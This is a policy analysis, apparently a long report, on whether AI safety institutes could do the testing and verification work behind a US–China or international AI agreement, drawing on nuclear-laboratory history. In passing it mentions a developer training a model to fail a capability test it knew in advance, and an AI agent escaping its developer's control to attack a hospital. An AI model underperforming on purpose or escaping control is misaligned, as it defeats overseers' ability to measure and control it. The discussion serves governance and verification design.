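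The laboratories also had powerful supporters in Congress. From 1946 to 1977, a joint committee worked almost entirely on overseeing atomic energy, and its members came to know the subject and the people involved. Pete Domenici, a senator for New Mexico from 1973 to 2009, spent years chairing the subcommittee that funds the laboratories. Los Alamos employs thousands of voters in New Mexico, whereas the US centre is too small to affect a senator's re-election. One of the centre's most prominent supporters is OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give it more money and backing. That support is welcome, but it comes from a company whose models the centre tests.

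The weapons laboratories' position ultimately rested on the country having nuclear weapons that somebody had to look after. A president who closed the laboratories would immediately have needed another organisation to do the same work. If a president closed the US centre, companies would go on releasing models, and most people would notice nothing until something went wrong. A law or a long contract can make an institute harder to abolish, but it can't make the government depend on the institute.

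The protections worked better for institutions than for individuals. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war and had later advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The protections also had a drawback, which was that they helped the laboratories resist limits on testing. Domenici himself voted against the test ban treaty in 1999. An AI safety institute with the same protections would have no weapons to defend, but it might come to give advice that kept its budget growing.

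### Two bills in Congress

Two proposals would give the US centre a basis in law. Transformer set out their contents and progress in mid-July 2026:

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Puts the centre's present work into law | Adds the licensing and oversight of independent auditors |
| Money | $20 million | $100 million |
| Location | Orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST | Moves it out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department |
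| Progress | The House Science Committee had debated and amended it | Not yet introduced |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the larger bill. Most Democrats consider its provision to override state AI laws too broad, and Transformer judged that this had left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. Under the draft, frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

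Supporters also tried to put more money into the AI Security and Innovation Act, but they were stopped by a House rule that bars a bill from giving an agency more than the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for the American centre is $20 million, which would double its regular budget and is about a quarter of the UK institute's planned £60 million a year. The $100 million in the larger bill would have given the American centre more than the UK institute.

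Neither proposal had become law by mid-July, and the centre's budget had not changed by November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

The smaller bill would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, since people could expect their jobs to exist after the next election. It would have made less difference to the events of 2026, because a list of duties in a statute would not have kept Burns in his job or given Fall a place among the officials who discussed Mythos and Fable. Congress could require the president to hear the centre's advice before he restricts a model, but could not make him follow it.

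The missing reports are the easiest problem to solve by law. Congress could require the centre to send its assessments unaltered to the president and the relevant committees, in secret where necessary, as the weapons laboratory directors already do. This would cost almost nothing. Senators considering an AI agreement would then know what the government's testers had found, even if the president didn't want them to.

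## Could the institutes do the technical work of an international agreement?

Before two governments could limit AI models by agreement, their testers would need to get the same results when measuring the same model. The testers would also have to devise checks that both governments accept and help diplomats negotiate the details. AI safety institutes have been practising joint measurement since November 2024, when ten members formed a network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

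They first called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, then renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The narrower focus may help if the network's methods ever enter a treaty, because governments can agree on how to take a measurement even if they disagree about what is safe.

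### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore's testers scored it at 89.9 per cent, the British at 94.8 and the Americans at 96.4. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three teams then shared their code and the model's answers, and found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed the model different lengths of working. Once these differences were removed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

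The gap was wider on a reading test, though nobody had made a mistake. The British score was 73.3 out of 100, Singapore's was 77.5 and the American score was 82.7. The American testers had let the model reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions to it. If a treaty had set a limit of 80, honest testers would have disagreed about compliance, with the Americans reporting a breach and the other two reporting none.

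American and Soviet scientists had a similar dispute over seismic readings in 1959. The three institutes resolved the differences in their maths scores within weeks because they showed each other everything and none of them had a stake in the result. Testers whose government was accused of breaking a treaty would be under much more pressure.

In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, which tested whether a model behaves differently when asked the same question in another language. It used two open-weight models and ten languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

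The third exercise tested agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report on the exercise, lists 70 contributors from nine members of the network. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks.

Agents proved harder to score than chatbots. In the fraud and privacy tests, two other models graded each agent's actions, and they disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages they were more lenient than the humans. In the cyber tests, the simulated computers had faults that affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed, and these may have caused some of the failures. A government accused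 of breaking an agreement on the basis of such a test could use these problems to challenge the result.

The cyber testers also found that doubling each agent's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. They warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and the UK institute has found that it doesn't hold for the newest ones. A testing rule written into a treaty could therefore be out of date within a year, and the institutes would have to keep revising it together.

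### What the network has agreed

The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to best practice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, score every model's answers by the same rules, and record each change to the procedure. It allows them to give different models different instructions when they want to measure the most each model can do. Under that rule, the American testers' extra work on the reading test in 2024 was good practice.

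The guide covers tests that software can mark automatically, but not how to interpret results. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. Most of the evidence that would matter in an arms control agreement comes from these kinds of test. The UK institute's simulated attacks, for example, are agent tests. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

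The members also have not agreed on how much testers should tell each other. The Canadian institute argues for openness about methods, but would withhold dangerous test material and successful ways of getting past safeguards. Allies can probably accept that because they trust each other to have done the hidden part properly, but rivals would find it much harder.

The guide is meant for outside evaluators and for businesses and governments that want to adopt AI, so judging it as a draft treaty annex would be unfair. The network's most useful contribution to arms control may be the 70 people who worked on the agent tests. They have argued over scoring rules with foreign colleagues and found out why their results differed, which is experience a delegation would need.

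### A limit on training, step by step

Suppose two states agree that nobody in either country will train a model able to take over a well-defended computer network in at least half its attempts. Each government would need to answer these questions about the other:

| Question | Would a capability test answer it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as crossing the line? | Yes, once both sides have fixed the network, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts | None |
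| Are the models the other side has declared below the line? | Partly: a success proves a breach, but a failure doesn't prove compliance | None, if testers get full access |
| Is this the developer's most capable model? | No | Records of every saved version |
| Will a model still in training cross the line? | Partly, if testers can examine it during training | The training plan and the computing power used so far |
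| Is anyone training a model in secret? | No | Chip sales, and the location and power use of data centres |
| Is a declared data centre doing what its owner says? | No | Logs of its work, and checks on them |
| Could someone push a finished model over the line later? | Partly, if testers repeat the test with better tools and a bigger budget | Notice of further training |

Even the definition takes some care, because luck can affect whether a model meets it. If the rule is five successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent will pass about 15 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60 per cent will fail about 17 per cent of the time. If the rule is 25 successes in 50 attempts, the weaker model will very rarely pass and the stronger one will fail about 6 per cent of the time. At the median price of running GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK institute's hardest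 network, 50 attempts would cost about $8,400, which governments could easily afford.

Testing a declared model is harder between rivals than between allies. The testers need a version without safeguards, which would give the other side's government a working cyber weapon. They also have to keep the test secret, because a developer who knew it in advance could train the model to fail. But a government is unlikely to accept a finding that it broke the agreement if the finding comes from a test it has never seen. The two sides could build the test network together and run the model on computers that neither controls alone, but then neither could surprise the other with the test.

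The agreement forbids training such a model, not just releasing it, so testers who examine only finished models would discover a breach after it had happened. They would need to test saved versions during training and order a stop while the model's ability was still some margin below the prohibited level. Nobody knows how large that margin should be, because ability can jump between one model and the next, as it did from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

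Testers can't run a capability test on a secret model, so the evidence would have to come from the hardware. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity and a very large number of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Inspectors could start with the chipmakers' sales records, look for large data centres in satellite images and power connections, and ask the owners to account for their chips. But smuggled chips would be missing from the records, and a company can rent computing power in another country. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Two states therefore could not rely on inspecting only their own territories.

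The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, so finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is being used for. One possible check uses the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. An inspector could take one copy, repeat the next short stretch of training and see whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. The check would expose the developer's data and methods, much as the American cable threatened to expose Soviet bomb designs in the 1980s.

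The institutes could begin work on the definition now and test any declared model they were allowed to examine. They would need developers' records to follow a model through training. Intelligence agencies, customs officers and chipmakers are much better placed than the institutes to find secret data centres.

### Washington and Beijing start talking

An agreement between the United States and China would matter most. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

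They had already held a first exchange that month, led by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials were preparing the next one, due on 27 November, within the existing trade talks. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the 27 November exchange took place.

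The planned agenda included work for testers. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for shared definitions of a major risk and of a serious loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents governments must report, and how quickly.

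The incident channel may need technical staff sooner than any treaty does. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, someone would have to work out whether it had escaped its developer's control or was carrying out an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that it is unclear how either government could reassure the other, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who might work through existing safety institutions. The US centre's testers would be a reasonable choice, since they examine how such agents behave.

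Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but he gave no details of what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That agreement may be valuable, but testing models can't verify it because it concerns how armed forces give orders.

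Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He is probably right, but the two governments could still make smaller agreements. A common definition of an incident, for example, would require much the same technical work as the first row of a treaty on training.

### China's counterpart

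China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which introduced itself to foreign governments around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition rather than a single government laboratory, and its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Some members test models, but at first the association mainly represented China in international discussions about AI safety.

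A coalition may be able to call on more researchers than a small agency. But a foreign negotiator would find it harder to tell whether the coalition's members speak for the government, and would need to know this before relying on a result they had agreed to. American negotiators in Geneva in 1958 did not doubt that the Soviet scientists spoke for their government, because a senior diplomat sat with them.

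The association does not belong to the international network and took no part in its three joint exercises. It is unclear whether any foreign institute has run a test with it. The British and American bodies have assessed Chinese models, most recently Kimi K3, but they worked with each other.

Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, but the leading American developers keep theirs private, so China would have good reason to demand equal access in an agreement. The US government would then have to persuade Anthropic and OpenAI to let Chinese testers examine their models, only months after it reportedly asked them to withhold new models from British testers.

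### Weapons scientists after 1991

American and Russian weapons scientists faced at least as much suspicion when they began to work together. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories visited Livermore and Los Alamos. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his Livermore counterpart soon made the return visit to Sarov and Snezhinsk, closed cities that Soviet maps had left out. Some of the scientists already knew each other from the joint test explosions of 1988. Hecker later collected American and Russian participants' recollections in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016).

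They began with physics that both sides could discuss without revealing weapon designs. In 1993 Los Alamos and Sarov ran joint experiments that used explosives to produce extremely strong magnetic fields. The following year the laboratories took on a more urgent problem. Russia had large amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in poorly guarded buildings, and staff who had gone months without full pay. American scientists helped their Russian colleagues install detectors at the gates, improve locks and keep accurate inventories.

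Some of the laboratories' later work came closer to verification. From 1996 the two governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency looked for a way to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing its secret shape or exact composition. Scientists' answer was an "information barrier":

1. Instruments measure the radiation from the closed container.
2. A computer, cut off from everything else, compares the readings with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium.
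3. The inspector sees only a green light or a red one.

Sarov built a working version and demonstrated it in 2009, but inspectors never used such a system under an agreement. Assuring both sides that nobody had tampered with the equipment proved about as difficult as the physics.

A capability test could work on the same principle. The developer's model and the other side's secret test would go into a sealed computer that reported only whether the model had exceeded a set capability threshold. But testers could not read the test records to check for cheating or faulty equipment, as the institutes have found they need to do in their own agent tests. The yes-or-no result would be enough only if both sides had already spent a long time checking that the test worked.

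The scientists' cooperation lasted about two decades. Russia's security services increasingly restricted it, and after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 both governments cut back what remained. By then the laboratories had helped secure a great deal of dangerous material, but they could not keep the cooperation going without political support.

The 1990s were also an unusually favourable time for cooperation. The Cold War had ended, the Russian laboratories badly needed money, and the American government was willing to pay. China's AI companies don't need American money, and they compete directly with American companies. The 1988 explosions are a more encouraging precedent in this respect, because American and Soviet scientists carried them out while their governments were still rivals.

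American and Chinese testers could start similarly small, with an open-weight model that both can download. They could run the same tests, exchange their logs and work out why their scores differed, as the Americans did with Britain and Singapore in 2024. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and each would learn whether the other's testers were competent. But Hecker could show Russian colleagues round his own laboratory, with his government's permission, whereas the US centre can't offer Chinese testers a visit to OpenAI.

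### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants Britain to bring the two sides and everyone else into a wider agreement. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, would work under British leadership towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). He hopes G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit, the dates of which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) gives as 27 and 28 November 2027.

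10 Downing Street has promised that the UK institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other governments. This goes well beyond testing models for ministers, because an institute that drafts the standards would help decide what the agreement required, as the weapons scientists did in Geneva in 1958.

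Britain has a good case for the job. Its institute has tested models from several competing companies and coordinates the international network. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that in April the institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos drew considerable interest abroad (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Britain and Canada have since agreed to work on common security standards and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*). In December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain and India could lead the way on such standards (ANI, *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*).

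An honest broker could also help in a technical dispute like the one in 1959. A British tester respected by both Washington and Beijing might persuade them to accept a result that neither would accept from the other.

But Beijing has reasons to doubt that Britain is neutral. Britain shares intelligence with the United States, and the UK institute assesses Chinese models together with the US centre. The institute also depends on American companies for its best evidence, and it lost access to one of their models in September 2026. China would have to wonder whether a British tester could publish a finding that Washington disliked and still get access to the next American model.

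Britain can't veto anyone's frontier development either. Kendall's "middle powers" included France, Germany and Canada, but Reuters noted that five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the middle powers signed a compact without the United States and China, they could set conditions for selling models in their own countries, which would have some value, but they could not inspect most of the data centres where a dangerous model might be trained.

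The American president is the most immediate obstacle. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, so he could block a compact that bound all its members. According to the summary in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government might need something like a "coalition of the willing". Few people knew what form the compact would take, and Burnham was expected to begin with private talks instead of pressing for commitments in Miami.

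Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" suggests that he objects less to an arrangement with Xi than to a global one. Britain would then have a smaller role, but it might still be useful. American and Chinese negotiators could adopt a British test without giving Britain a vote, and the UK institute could start by publishing a test that testers in both countries can run.

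## Would another body fit the role better?

The US centre has about 30 people, no statute establishing it and only an acting director, so Washington might do better to give the job to another body. The debate is mostly American, since Britain has concentrated its testing in one institute and the EU has given its AI Office the legal power to evaluate models. The table gives each candidate a rough score on the five tasks as of December 2026, though the last candidate does not exist yet.

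| Candidate | Inside knowledge | Cost of a limit | Means of checking | Negotiations | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Some | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| Weapons laboratories | Some | Poor | Good | Good | Some |
| Other FFRDCs | Some | Poor | Good | Some | Some |
| Company scientists | Good | Good, but with a stake in the answer | Some | Poor | Poor |
| Independent evaluators | Some | Some | Some | Poor | Some |
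| State laboratory that trains frontier models | Good, if it keeps up | Good, but with a stake in the answer | Good | Good | Some |

### The National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which also put it in charge of judging which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. Much of the order concerns defence. Agencies must secure their networks, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can look for software flaws and distribute the fixes. Section 3 deals with the models themselves. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) provides for the following:

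1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret way of measuring how good a model is at advanced cyber operations.
2. They also had to fix the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
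3. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.
4. A developer may ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
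6. Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or government approval before release.

The second clause is badly drafted. Its literal meaning is that the director determines the threshold, but most commentators take the clause to mean that he also decides which models are above the threshold.

The order does not name the US centre. It requires agencies to consult the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, about the benchmark, but NIST is not among those the NSA director must consult. Transformer reported in July that the centre was nevertheless expected to play a "crucial" part.

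Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute notes in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that a company can refuse access but can't refuse the label, and can't see or contest the benchmark. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days of access, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it in May. David Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

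Unlike the institutes, the NSA can intercept communications, so it might overhear the people involved if a foreign government trained a model in secret. It also has hackers with security clearances and classified facilities for them to work in, and presidents are used to relying on its intelligence. It would therefore be good at finding hidden activity and at assuring a president that a rival was keeping to an agreement.

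The main criticism, made by Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, which leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch a mistake. Mistakes are likely in work this new. The UK institute's hardest test had a misconfigured router that made the attack easier, and outsiders know about the fault because the institute published it. A similar fault in a secret test could go unnoticed for years and lead Washington to restrict a harmless model or clear a dangerous one.

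Some secrecy is necessary, but the government could publish the threshold and keep only the tests secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export-control rules have worked this way for decades. They state, for example, the encryption key length that brings a product under the rules, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified. An international agreement would need at least this much openness, because two governments can't agree on a threshold that only one of them has seen.

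So far the administration has instead kept the whole framework secret. It finished the framework by the beginning of August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but the public knows little else about how it works. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. The UK institute would want to know whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, but Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside could tell.

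Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy by arguing that there isn't much to hide, since private companies know far more about AI safety than the government does. It says the reviews are really meant to give Washington a head start on what is coming, for attack as well as defence. This may well be right, but it raises a more serious objection to the NSA than secrecy does. Part of the agency's work is breaking into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it greatly. If a president asked whether to accept a limit on such models, the NSA would be advising on its own future equipment, much as Livermore did when it advised on test bans.

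Its remit is also narrow, because the executive order covers only hacking. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy say they want the reviews to cover biological and chemical weapons, the automation of AI research and models that companies use only internally. In August officials told developers that open-weight models would not go through the tests, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. The NSA can still download and test such models, but the US centre already does this, and its assessment of Kimi K3 is public.

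Thirty days should be enough to run a test that already exists. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK institute's hardest network in a median time of about 15 hours, so testers could repeat that test many times in a month. They could not build a new one in that time, since this one took five months to build. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the institute quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, says outside evaluators working with the companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they were given.

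The framework may be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies are unlikely to refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic, whose Mythos and Fable models came under export controls ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The argument is persuasive about pressure on the companies, but it shows little about the NSA because officials made both decisions before the framework was ready.

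An openly compulsory system would need a new law or an existing statute behind it, as Just Security explains. In November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced such a bill, the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA their models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

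The bill would expand the NSA's role and deepen its knowledge of how companies train their models. It lapses in January, when the current Congress ends. Democrats then take over both chambers, so a new version would have a better chance of a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House, neither of which is large enough to override a veto without Republican votes.

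Even with legal backing, the NSA would make a poor negotiator. China would not let an American spy agency examine its models, or accept the agency's finding of a breach if it came from a secret test. In Britain, GCHQ helps the UK institute with its tests, which makes good use of the spies' expertise and leaves the institute able to talk to foreign governments.

### The weapons laboratories

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have the size, secure buildings, large computers and decades of experience in checking agreements that the US centre most lacks. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, counted more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including these three. The three laboratories' directors already report to Congress in terms that a president can't alter.

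They also do a lot of work with AI. Los Alamos and Sandia are leading 13 projects in the Genesis Mission, the department's $5 billion programme to speed up research with AI (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). The projects cover subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons programme, has worked with Amazon to set up the first cloud system cleared for its classified weapons data.

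Most of this is about using AI, though, which is different from knowing how to build a frontier model. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency's head, Brandon Williams, said nuclear weapons work had made it the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but that with AI the government "can no longer set the pace". A Livermore physicist who went to Geneva to talk about AI would have to ask a company such as OpenAI how frontier models are built.

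The boldest attempt to change this came from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would put a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department:

- It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measure of the computing used.
- Developers would have to hand over, on request, the system's code, training data and weights, and detailed information about its training.
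- They could not deploy the system without complying, and each day of a violation would cost at least $1 million.
- The department would run classified tests, with independent assessors where feasible, and give each developer a formal report.
- Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing.
- The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

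No AI safety institute has access of this kind. With training records from several companies, government scientists could estimate what would be lost under a ceiling on computing power. The bill would also treat anyone who takes steps to start training such a system as a developer, so the department could ask questions before a model was finished, which an agreement to limit training would require. Monitoring hardware is also closer to the laboratories' traditional skills than testing a chatbot is.

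The bill names the department rather than the weapons laboratories, but the department keeps its classified computers and many of its weapons experts at those laboratories. Congress has shown little interest. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to a committee.

Others would move the US centre to another department instead. Transformer reports that some members of the House have considered the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A small team of testers could gain a lot there from colleagues who know how to run secret experiments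 and how inspections work. A laboratory contractor can also hire people outside the civil service.

But the Energy Department would have its own conflict of interest. It is spending $5 billion in the hope that AI will speed up science, and it needs the companies' models and computers for that work. A laboratory director whose fusion programme relied on the next frontier model would not be a neutral adviser on whether anyone should train it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split up the commission in 1974.

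*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal of November 2026, would give the laboratories a smaller role that suits them better. They would help NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies write a public scale of hazards for AI models, with safeguards for each level. The scale would follow the Energy Department's existing categories for nuclear facilities. The laboratories know how to do this kind of classification, and they would be one of several contributors.

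### Contractors as a second opinion

The Federation of American Scientists' answer to the NSA's double role is to bring in other FFRDCs. The Defense Department would designate some of them as assessors of frontier models, and the responsible agencies would keep the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in much this way. Liu suggests four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
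- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cyber security, have secure facilities and already hold Defense Department contracts. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so unlike most commercial evaluators, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Their long contracts would also let them keep people on a negotiation for years.

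Liu concedes that an extra assessor takes time and resources but thinks this is manageable. Time may be harder to find than resources. If the NSA and an FFRDC have to share 30 days, one of them will have to rush its assessment unless they test the model at the same time.

Independence from the companies is also not enough. Los Alamos and Livermore are FFRDCs too, and they still had a stake in nuclear testing. Liu sees the four centres' working relationships with the agencies responsible for the benchmark as an advantage. But the NSA belongs to the department that would designate them, and a contractor who found the NSA's benchmark worthless would have to say so to a customer. JASON had the same difficulty in 1995, but most of its members had other jobs to go back to, unlike the staff of a defence contractor.

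Congress could get around this by commissioning some of the reviews itself, as six of its members did in 1987 when they asked for Ray Kidder's opinion on the stockpile. A joint committee on AI, like the one that used to oversee atomic energy, would be a natural body to request them. Chris Van Hollen supported the idea, but on 1 December he lost the Senate Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who, according to Lau and colleagues, has not taken a position on it.

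FFRDCs would be best as reviewers. They could find the misconfigured router, but they have no more access to the companies' training records than the US centre does, so they could say little about the burden a limit would impose.

### Company scientists and the evaluators they let in

The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them, and much of the best current information stays inside those companies. This was less of a problem a few years ago. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, data and training in 2020, and that Google published scaling laws in 2022, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. A negotiator would start with such laws to estimate how much a ceiling on computing power would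 limit performance.

Fist and colleagues want the companies to resume publishing, and argue that competitors in America and China probably know most of what they would publish already. They propose requiring publication only on matters such as risk management and incidents. If they are right about the competitors, voluntary publication would give away little and would improve every other candidate on this list.

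Governments can also consult the companies' scientists, as Eisenhower consulted Teller. The objection, as it was then, is that a limit would cost their employers money. But the scientists don't all agree with their employers. CBS News reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools for pacing automated AI research. Congress could ask for one of them by name, as it asked for Kidder, but the company could refuse, and the employee might need legal protection to testify without its permission.

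Independent evaluators are outsiders who could get close to the models. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. If the companies keep their word, evaluators could watch a model during training, talk to the researchers and see versions that never go on sale, which the UK institute can rarely do. Later that month six technology companies signed the White House accord with Trump. It provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

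Both schemes have the same weakness. They are voluntary, and a company that hires its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year. Four days after Amodei's announcement, a group of organisations including ARI (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want the law to require independent audits.

Several proposals would establish the evaluators' role in law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to set standards and an independent auditor to confirm that a model meets them before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, according to Baker Botts'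 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

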